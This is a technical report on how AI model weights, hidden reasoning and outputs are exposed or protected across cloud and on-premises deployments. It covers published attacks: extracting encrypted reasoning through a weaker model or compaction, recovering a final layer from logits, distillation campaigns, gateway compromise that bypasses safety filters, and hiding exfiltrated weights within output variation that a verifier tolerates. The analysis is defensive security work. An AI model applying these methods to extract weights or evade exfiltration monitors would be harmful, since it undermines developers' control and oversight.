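| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented |
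| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Probably Google | Google's |
| Gemini on customers' premises | Google supplies the software | The customer's |

### Amazon Bedrock and the Claude Platform

Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from many developers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that each developer has one "Model Deployment Account" in every region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS fully copies the developer's inference and training software into the account. The developer has no access to the account, so it can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts.

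This protects customers' privacy, but it prevents the developer from monitoring its own weights. If somebody on the Bedrock team copied them, the developer would have to rely on AWS to notice the theft and report it.

OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock as a limited preview in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) says that agents built with the new service do all their inference on Bedrock. GPT-5.5 followed in June, when InfoQ (2026) reported OpenAI's assurance that customers' data would not go to model providers. The GPT-5.6 models became generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, according to Amazon (2026). AWS's description of deployment accounts covers all model providers, so OpenAI presumably gives up access as Anthropic does. Amazon therefore runs models from two leading developers, whose models compete with each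 other and with Amazon's own.

AWS customers can also buy Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. They can log in with their AWS accounts, but Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that data is processed outside the AWS boundary. This boundary marks which company is responsible for the data, so Anthropic could still be renting AWS machines. AWS lists both companies as data processors for the Claude Platform, and only itself for Bedrock. It also warns that its certifications and audit reports do not cover the platform, and recommends Bedrock to customers that need them, such as those that must meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard.

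Customers with the strictest privacy rules tend to choose the service that gives the developer the least control over its weights. A developer that wants these customers therefore has a commercial reason to hand its weights to the cloud provider.

### Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud

Foundry is Microsoft's marketplace for models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions of Claude, one "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, and one "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the model servers in both, while Microsoft handles the customer's login and billing. With the Azure version, Anthropic has to trust Microsoft's hardware and data centre staff, but Microsoft doesn't choose the code that runs beside the weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms that Anthropic runs inference on Azure and is the data processor.

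These terms changed several times in 2026. In April, Claude on Foundry ran only on Anthropic-hosted infrastructure, according to a customer's post on a Microsoft forum (Sondre, 2026, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*). By July there was a version hosted on Azure, but InfoQ (2026) reported that content flagged by automatic safeguards could still leave Azure for Anthropic to review. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because of how Anthropic's models were hosted. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, flagged content from the Azure version stayed on Azure infrastructure, although the only regional data zone was still in the United States.

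Azure customers can run Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on either Microsoft's or Anthropic's infrastructure, but they can use the Fable and Mythos models only on Anthropic's. Some older models, such as Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, are also missing from Microsoft's infrastructure, while AWS offers Fable 5 and 5.1 through Bedrock. The reason may therefore be technical or commercial, though it could also be a security precaution for the most capable models.

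Microsoft provides the infrastructure and is the data processor for models that it hosts itself on Foundry. It has traditionally run OpenAI's models on Azure this way, so OpenAI probably depends on Microsoft much as it depends on AWS for Bedrock.

There is less evidence about Google Cloud. Sondre writes that Claude runs on Google's own infrastructure there, and quotes Anthropic documentation in which a promise to send no conversation data to Anthropic applied to Google's Vertex AI and to Bedrock, but not yet to Foundry. If Anthropic receives no conversations, Google probably runs the model servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list both Vertex AI and Bedrock as services where the cloud company provides the inference. Any other developer whose model Google runs this way would have to trust Google with the weights and code as well as the building.

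### What a promise of no operator access rests on

Cloud companies often promise that their staff cannot read customers' data. They can support this promise with the design of the system, a contract or an outside audit. AWS offers all three for Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its virtual machines.

The design gives AWS staff no way to log in to the host or read a virtual machine's memory, so a bribed operator with an ordinary staff account can't simply look through a machine for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that cloud companies also avoid installing their own control programs inside customers' virtual machines, because these would give the operator another way in.

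AWS's service terms also contain the promise, so a customer could sue if AWS broke it. This gives AWS a strong reason to keep the promise, but a court order could not undo the theft of a model.

NCC Group audited Nitro's design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider such reviews useful because outsiders have difficulty checking these controls themselves. A design review is good evidence that AWS did not leave operators a way in, but weaker evidence that every machine matches the design several years later.

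AWS's promise about Nitro covers customer content, which includes the weights when a model's owner rents the machines. But on Bedrock, the account that contains the weights belongs to an AWS team. Nitro can keep other AWS staff out of that team's virtual machines, but it can't protect the weights from the people who decide what runs there.

AWS has reduced this risk with Mantle, a newer inference engine for Bedrock. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, an AWS post from December 2025, explains that Mantle has no remote login tools or serial consoles. Mantle runs only software updates that AWS has signed, and hardware attestation backs the services that handle weights. These measures make it much harder for one Bedrock engineer to copy a model.

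But AWS writes and signs the software, so enough colluding staff, or staff acting on orders from senior management, could produce a properly signed version that exports the weights. The post does not mention model owners checking the attestations or approving updates themselves. Owners who want that protection could use attested key release with their own KMS.

The post also promises that no operator can access customers' prompts or answers, but as of November 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes that promise "subject to" measures against misuse. AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. Some customers are exempt, and AWS doesn't share the stored data with the model's developer.

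Securosis, a security research company, complained in July that AWS had introduced new retention terms without warning. There are good reasons to check for misuse of a powerful model, and none of these exceptions gives anyone access to weights. But they show that a company that builds a system without operator access can later change it. A model owner relying on such a design should require advance notice of changes in the contract.

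### On the customer's premises

NVIDIA compares its reference architecture for running a secret model on a customer's machines (section 3) with two common alternatives. An ordinary online service protects the developer's weights but requires customers to send their data away. An openly published model lets customers keep their data in-house, but anyone can copy the weights. With confidential computing, the developer is meant to keep exclusive control of the weights and source code. The customer controls what goes in, where the outputs go, and what operational data anyone may log. Both parties can verify that the approved software is running.

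The developer takes a greater physical risk when the model runs on a customer's own servers than when it runs in a large cloud. The customer can remove a server and tamper with it for months, and the developer may see only that a machine has gone offline. An attack like TEE.fail could also let the customer forge the processor attestations that key release depends on. NVIDIA's claim of exclusive control therefore holds only if the customer doesn't attack its own hardware. A developer could reduce the risk by offering only older models this way, or by choosing customers that would lose far more from a scandal than they could gain from a stolen model.

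Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, using Nvidia Blackwell machines with confidential computing. The terms may have changed since, but the physical risk is the same for any model with secret weights that runs in a customer's building. The product includes a version for networks with no outside connection, which suits governments with secret data. Google couldn't remotely monitor the weights on such a network or quickly withdraw a key.

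### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, uses confidential computing mainly to protect customers from itself and from the cloud company. In its Model Vault Encrypted service, each customer has dedicated machines with a confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. The customer's software checks the attestation and then encrypts each request with a key generated inside the TEE. Cohere's *Security Model* says that Cohere, the cloud company, the Kubernetes control plane and the network cannot read the requests.

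The document is unusually open about what customers still have to trust, which includes the processor and GPU, Intel's attestation service, the build pipeline, the container images and the customer's own computers. Most of Cohere's part is open source, and its build process is reproducible. Some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware maker and the cloud company are closed source, so customers can't inspect them, although attestation can prove their version.

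Cohere also lists the remaining risks:

- Side-channel attacks, such as those that measure timing.
- Attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the chip.
- Observation of metadata, including the size and timing of requests and the name of the model.
- Loss of service, because the infrastructure operator can stop the machines.

The physical risk may be larger than this list suggests. Cohere's examples are power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing, which sound like work for a specialist laboratory, but the TEE.fail attack needed only cheap equipment. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* states that a dump of encrypted memory gives an attacker "nothing useful". TEE.fail is a counterexample because it recovered signing keys.

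Cohere's explicit promises cover only prompts and answers. The primer mentions that weights also pass through GPU memory, so the same hardware should help hide them from the cloud company. But hiding the weights would also require encrypted storage and attested key release, which Cohere's two documents do not describe.

### OpenAI's terms for data centres abroad

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI works with governments to build AI data centres in their countries. The security terms it published for the programme in 2025 contain few technical details. They mention hardware-backed security, cryptographic safeguards, and measures against physical attacks and insiders. In them, OpenAI also promises that nobody will gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone who has access.

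OpenAI can control whom it authorises, but a government could send police into a data centre without its approval. Whether the weights stayed secret would then depend on the hardware protections and on whether staff could shut down the machines in time.

The most useful commitment may be to assess the risks before each deployment of a new model. OpenAI says that some advanced models may be incompatible with certain locations. If it keeps a model out of a country, nobody can steal the weights from a data centre there.

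### Is a cloud company's executive an insider?

In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. The policy in question was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2. It included a set of safeguards called ASL-3, under which Anthropic had to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the weights. Corporate espionage teams were on the list of attackers it had to withstand. Habryka's argument went roughly as follows:

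1. The promise covers corporate espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These companies offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by arranging small changes to the access logs.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights.
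5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against attackers it promised to withstand.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and a 50% chance that at least one had a team capable of it. He also did not call Anthropic's use of these clouds especially reckless. His main concern was whether the policy could be taken literally.

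Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 change to the policy dealt with the concern.

That change had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop. Anthropic called it a minor revision. The policy defined the risk as coming from an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that cloud staff with such access could count as insiders, citing a definition from the US agency CISA. He also doubted that executives would approve a theft from a business partner.

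Habryka answered that everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy used the wider phrase about systems.

This clarification weakened Karnofsky's position. If only authorised people are sophisticated insiders, an Amazon executive without authorisation isn't one, and ASL-3 should cover an attack by that executive. Karnofsky guessed that such an executive would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he was not personally confident of this.

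Another commenter defended the cloud providers, arguing that physical access to a server does not give someone access to its data, and that NCC Group had found "no gaps" in Nitro that would compromise AWS's claims. Someone replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic implied that current data centres were not ready for them.

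Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, which suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. If Anthropic meant to exclude thousands of people at other companies, it should have written that in the policy.

The claim that a team could extract the weights is plausible but unproven. TEE.fail shows that physical access can defeat the protections of Intel and AMD processors, but nobody in the discussion demonstrated an attack on the machines that run Claude. NCC Group examined whether operators had a built-in way to reach customers' data, not whether a team with tools could break the hardware, so its review does little to settle the question.

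Habryka may also have overestimated the importance of physical access. On Bedrock, AWS owns the accounts and signs the code, so an executive with enough cooperation could order a software change instead of sending a team to open servers. Many engineers might have to know about the change, which would make the theft harder to keep secret.

In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against non-state threats. Karnofsky said his main concern for models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. If Microsoft or Google stole Claude's weights, the theft would harm Anthropic's business but would be unlikely to give terrorists access to the model. Theft of a stronger model would matter more, because a rival could use the weights to speed up its own AI development.

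Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the new version still commits Anthropic, whatever its competitors do, to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's public summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 mention no clarification of who counts as an insider. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes an appendix of notes on the safety levels.

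## What does an attacker gain from the token-only components?

An intruder who controls the gateway, the router or the logs, but no machine that holds weights, can read what customers send, change what they receive, and use the model without paying or passing the safety filters. The intruder can't copy the model but, with enough of its answers, can train an imitation.

How much an attacker gains depends partly on where the owner enforces its rules, because an attacker who controls the gateway can bypass any rule enforced only there.

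### Prompts, passwords and keys

The gateway decrypts every request, so an intruder there can read prompts, answers and customers' API keys as they pass. A log store may hold weeks or months of the same conversations. These can also contain passwords from customers' files, because a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files and run commands on the customer's computer, sends the model whatever it reads.

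Publicly posted agent logs include encrypted blocks of the model's reasoning, which developers can't read and therefore can't check for secrets before posting. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decode these blocks. The method recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data from 315,320 blocks, or about one credential per 1,700 blocks. Genuine user sessions alone yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the personal data had never appeared in the user's input and came from the model's memory of earlier conversations.

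A provider's private logs could reveal more than published logs, since nobody has cleaned them for publication. Customers can replace stolen passwords and keys once they know about the theft, but they can't undo the disclosure of a confidential document.

Customers can also lose their keys through their own gateways. Many companies use an open-source package such as LiteLLM, which gives their programs one interface to several developers' models and stores the keys for all of them. A malicious release of such a package could steal all of those keys, and the AI developers would see only ordinary requests with valid credentials.

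### Altered answers and tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a command or open a file. The encryption that protects an answer on the internet starts at the gateway, so the customer's software can't tell whether the model or an attacker wrote a tool call. If the attacker changes one package name in an installation command, the agent may install the attacker's software. Some customers require a person to approve each command, but that person can easily miss a single changed letter.

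A compromised gateway can also put the weights at risk. Engineers at AI companies use their company's models to write code, and if their requests pass through the gateway, an intruder could insert a few lines into a program meant for the model servers. An agent with permission to deploy software would be an even better target. The gateway would then have indirect access to the weights, which an audit of its permissions would miss. The company can reduce this risk by giving those engineers a separate gateway and requiring a second person to review the code.

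The model server could also sign its answers so that customers' software could detect changes. End-to-end encryption like Cohere's (section 8) would also keep the gateway from reading the conversation, but any filter that needs the text would then have to run inside the trusted execution environment.

### Use without payment, filters or limits

In a typical service, the model server accepts whatever the router forwards, so an intruder on the router can submit requests that nobody bills, counts or filters.

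The model's training to refuse harmful requests still applies, but attackers can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model ignore that training. An ordinary customer who keeps trying jailbreaks risks setting off a filter and losing the account, while the intruder could try thousands without either consequence.

The owner can look for this kind of misuse by comparing the number of tokens the model servers produce with the number the billing system records. This works only if the first count comes directly from the model servers. Anthropic's idea of having the loader require a classifier's signature (section 2) would also help, because an intruder on the router could no longer skip the classifier.

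### Hidden reasoning

Many leading models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Providers normally show customers a summary at most, because the full text is valuable training data for competitors and can contain harmful information that the answer leaves out. The model may need its earlier reasoning again when the conversation continues. To avoid storing this reasoning, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request.

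Panfilov and colleagues found that, in July 2026, these blocks worked in other conversations, in other users' accounts and often in other models from the same company. Their attack on Claude took two requests:

1. They asked Opus 4.8, a strong model, a question and kept the encrypted block.
2. They sent the block to the weaker Haiku 4.5 and asked it to copy out its own reasoning.

Anthropic's servers decrypted the block for Haiku, which transcribed the text. One fixed prompt was enough for Claude. OpenAI's weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, took more work, including different prompts for different blocks and extraction in pieces of under 50 tokens.

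The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The two were usually close across 120 programming problems. This is good evidence that the copies were nearly complete, although it can't rule out small errors.

No other Claude model the researchers tested could use blocks from Fable 5, so the blocks could evidently be restricted to one model. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

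An ordinary customer could do all this, but an intruder on a token-only component might find it easier. If the gateway encrypts the reasoning, an intruder there can read it before encryption. The encryption key would be even more valuable. Panfilov and colleagues infer from their experiments that each provider used one key for all its blocks, so a thief with that key could decrypt every block that customers had saved or posted. Encrypting the reasoning beside the model server, with a different key for each customer, would be safer.

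### Smuggling reasoning through compaction

OpenAI's first fixes, in August, left another way to get the reasoning out, through its compaction feature. This feature uses a model to compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer can't read. OpenAI recommends it for long interactions, where it reduces the text the model has to process and keeps the information needed for later turns.

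The security company Xint discovered in August that this item could carry hidden reasoning from one model to another. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes the attack, which Xint published on 26 October 2026. Xint generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, compacted the conversation, gave the result to the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and told them to repeat their input word for word. It recovered the reasoning at every reasoning-effort setting it tested.

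OpenAI's August fixes stopped customers from sending encrypted reasoning directly to a different model. The fixes did not apply to compaction, because it ran on the model that had produced the reasoning. Customers could then send the compacted item to an older model.

According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix. In a 30 September post, it had already confirmed researchers' reports of compaction flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. Xint argued that the technique made large-scale copying of OpenAI's models possible, but it did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered.

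OpenAI has since tied reasoning more closely to the conversation and model that produced it. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the API discards reasoning if somebody changes an earlier message in the conversation, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are OpenAI's own and concern attackers who use the API as customers do. The new safeguards would do little against an intruder on a component that handles the reasoning in plaintext.

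### Recovering the final layer from logits

Of the outputs discussed here, only full logits (the scores for every possible next token) let an attacker calculate actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover the last layer of two commercial models.

The last layer multiplies the model's final activations by a weight table W. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 (the length of its activation lists), W has 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 410 million weights. For a prompt p with final activations g(p), the logits are

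z(p) = W g(p).

Each list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of W. The list has 100,000 entries, but all such lists lie in a subspace with only 4,096 dimensions. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. Collect the logits for somewhat more than 4,096 different prompts and make them the columns of a table Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the unknown activations.
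2. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table into independent directions and measures the size of each.
3. Count the directions whose size is clearly above rounding error. There will be 4,096, which reveals the model's width.
4. Scale those directions by their sizes. The result is a table equal to WG, where G is an unknown table with 4,096 rows and columns.

The attacker recovers the final layer's 410 million weights only up to an unknown linear transformation G, which has about 17 million entries. The attacker can't work out G from the logits, because replacing the final layer W with WG and the activations g(p) with G⁻¹g(p) leaves the logits unchanged, as G and G⁻¹ cancel.

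No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits, so they reconstructed them. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. A log probability is a logit minus an amount shared by every token in that query. Subtracting the reference token's log probability from each of the others cancels this amount, and subtracting the bias then leaves the difference between each token's original logit and the reference token's.

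At four logits per query, the basic method needs 25,000 queries for one full list of logits and about 100 million for the whole layer in the example. Carlini and colleagues found ways to get more from each query. They recovered the final layers of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for about $4 and $12, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000, but did not do it.

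OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests refusing requests that combine a bias with log probabilities, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Adding noise to the logits would also help, but could make them less useful to customers.

An intruder behind the gateway may bypass some of this protection. If the gateway alone blocks the combination, the intruder can send it straight to the model server. If the model server exports full logits, the attack becomes very easy, because nine answers of 500 tokens contain about 4,500 lists of logits, which could be enough for the 4,096-wide model if the activations vary enough. The owner can prevent this by keeping the sampler on the accelerator and making the model server itself refuse to return more than a few log probabilities.

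An attacker who recovered the entire final layer would still lack nearly all of the model. In the trillion-weight example, that layer is only about a quarter of 1% of the model and can't answer a question without the other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers, because the calculation includes nonlinear steps that simple algebra can't reverse. They expected no immediate practical consequences from learning the final layer, though its width roughly indicates the model's size.

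### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

An attacker who has many of the model's answers can also use them for distillation, which trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. The student has its own weights, and its size and architecture can differ from the teacher's. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

An attacker can also use the teacher model as a grader. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes attackers asking a strong model to explain in detail how it judges answers, then using those explanations to transfer its reasoning to another model.

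On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the accusations:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
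|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extraction of chains of thought and training data, and attempted prompt injection against Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
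| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The advisory describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that remove identifying information, and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not allege that the government directed them.

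A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar activity, though both compete with the companies they accuse. Panfilov and colleagues looked for traces of it in several openly published models by giving them the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued in a strikingly similar way to the original, while a DeepSeek model did not. But the researchers wrote that the similarities "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*

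### A campaign from behind the gateway

Outside attackers spend much of their effort getting access and avoiding detection. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract reasoning, or about four each. OpenAI also linked over 15,000 users to related activity and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware says Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

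An intruder behind the gateway would not need an account, so sign-up checks, bans and regional restrictions would not stop them, and they would pay nothing for the answers. The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but this would also fail against an intruder who copied the answers sent to trusted customers.

Copying existing traffic might be the best approach because it requires no requests to the model, so systems that look for suspicious prompts wouldn't detect it. DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in the day described in section 4. An intruder who copied 1% of the answers from a service of that size would get about 1.7 billion tokens a day, enough to reach the scale alleged against Z.AI within days. One day's tokens would take up about 7 GB as text, far less than a terabyte of weights. However, the intruder couldn't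 choose the questions, and many of the answers would be routine.

Full logits would add information, since the student could learn the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative token. At 300 kB per token, the logits for a billion tokens would fill 300 TB, so an attacker would probably save only the highest ones for each token.

Hidden reasoning might help an attacker less than the efforts to steal it suggest. In its November study, OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning, the other from material that users can normally see, including reasoning summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when both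 students could use the most computing power tested, and it did worse when they had less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The study also suggests that an attacker could get much of the benefit from what users can normally see.

### A route to the model server

The router is on an internal network that customers can't normally reach, and the model server accepts messages from it. An intruder on the router can send the model server input that the gateway would have blocked, or try internal ports that are closed to the public. A flaw like those described in section 5 could then let the intruder run code on the model server, where the weights are.

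The owner can limit this by allowing the router to connect to only one port and having the model server check every message as untrusted input. The router also shouldn't hold credentials for the orchestrator, the key management service or weight storage.

### When losing outputs is as bad as losing weights

What an attacker gains depends largely on their goal. Someone who needs help with a single cyberattack may get as much from a few hours of unfiltered access to the model as from its weights, provided a jailbreak works. The owner can end that access, but this doesn't undo the harm from answers the attacker has already used. The checks that stop an intruder on the router from bypassing the filters for the most dangerous requests therefore deserve about as much protection as the weights.

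A rival developer would gain more from distillation, which means training a student model on the copied answers. This comes closest to weight theft as a lasting loss for the owner, because the rival keeps the student after the intrusion ends, can run it without the owner's filters, and can train it further. But the student is an imitation that the rival has to pay to train, and it may do well on the kinds of tasks in the copied answers and much worse on others. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can study its internal workings or retrain it directly.

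Stealing customers' data does not give the attacker the model, though it could harm more people than stealing the weights would. Altering answers amounts to weight theft only if it gives the attacker access to a component that holds the weights, as it could when the owner's engineers use the compromised gateway. The final layer is the only one of these gains that consists of weights, and it is probably the least useful to a thief.

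## Can the weights leave through the ordinary response path?

An intruder who controls a machine that holds the weights, perhaps through a flaw in a parser (section 5), still has to get the weights out of the data centre. In a carefully built service, the only way out is the link that carries answers to customers. The owner can't close that link without ending the service, but can limit its bandwidth.

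### A narrow link as a boundary

In the trillion-weight example, the weights take up 1 TB and an answer about 2 kB. If a device on the link lets through only as much data as the answers need, an intruder can't send more than that by any method. This limit doesn't depend on the weight holder working as intended, so the link is a trust boundary for the weights. However, it protects them only for a limited time, because an intruder who can send a little every day will eventually send everything.

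The device that enforces the egress limit has to be outside the intruder's control. The limit would be useless if it were set in the model server's own software or if a compromised orchestrator could raise it. It also has to cover every other connection out of the machines that hold the weights, such as those for monitoring, crash reports and backups.

The time needed to steal the weights is roughly

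T = S / (k × B × f),

where S is the size of the weights, k is the factor by which the thief can compress them, B is the amount of data the compromised machines send out per day, and f is the share of that traffic the thief can use without detection. With 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of traffic a day, the results are:

| Situation | k | f | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression, and nobody checks the traffic | 1 | 1 | 1 day |
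| Checks leave 0.5% of the traffic usable | 1 | 0.005 | 200 days |
| The same checks, with tenfold compression | 10 | 0.005 | 20 days |

One terabyte of output a day is realistic for a large text service. DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens a day (section 4) would come to about 0.7 TB of text.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced limits of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. They restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data left its internal systems, which helped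 it detect and respond to attacks.

The announcement gives no figure for the limits, which are among more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is aimed mainly at non-state attackers (section 8), so the limits are weak evidence of protection against an intelligence agency. The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

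It is also unclear whether the limits cover Claude in other companies' clouds. Jason Clinton's statement that ASL-3 protections apply in all deployment environments (section 8) suggests that they do, but on Bedrock AWS would have to enforce them, because Anthropic has no access to the account that contains the weights.

### Recomputing the answers

If nobody checks the content of the traffic, f is 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing f by recomputing some of the answers. A server draws each token using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed, so a second machine with the same model, question and seed should choose the same tokens.

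The system works as follows:

1. The API server records each question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs each question and recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It scores each recorded token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
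5. Security staff investigate if too many tokens look unlikely.

The third step takes less computation than generating the answer, because the verification server can process the whole recorded text in a single prefill pass.

Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs from the same prompt and seed. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests in a batch. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation.

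An intruder who wants to avoid detection can use only this leftover variation. Rinberg and colleagues calculate its capacity by counting the tokens the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the intruder has no choice there and can't convey anything. The calculation gives an upper bound on how much data any method could hide, including methods nobody has invented yet.

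The test covered four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It used 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the capacity remained usable, which gives the 200 days in the table.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, less than 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻² % (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the system wrongly labels dangerous. With 500-token answers, 1% would mean about five false alarms per answer, and 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 answers. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, which suggests 0.01% is intended. Even at that rate, a service of DeepSeek's size would get nearly 17 million false alarms a day if it checked everything.

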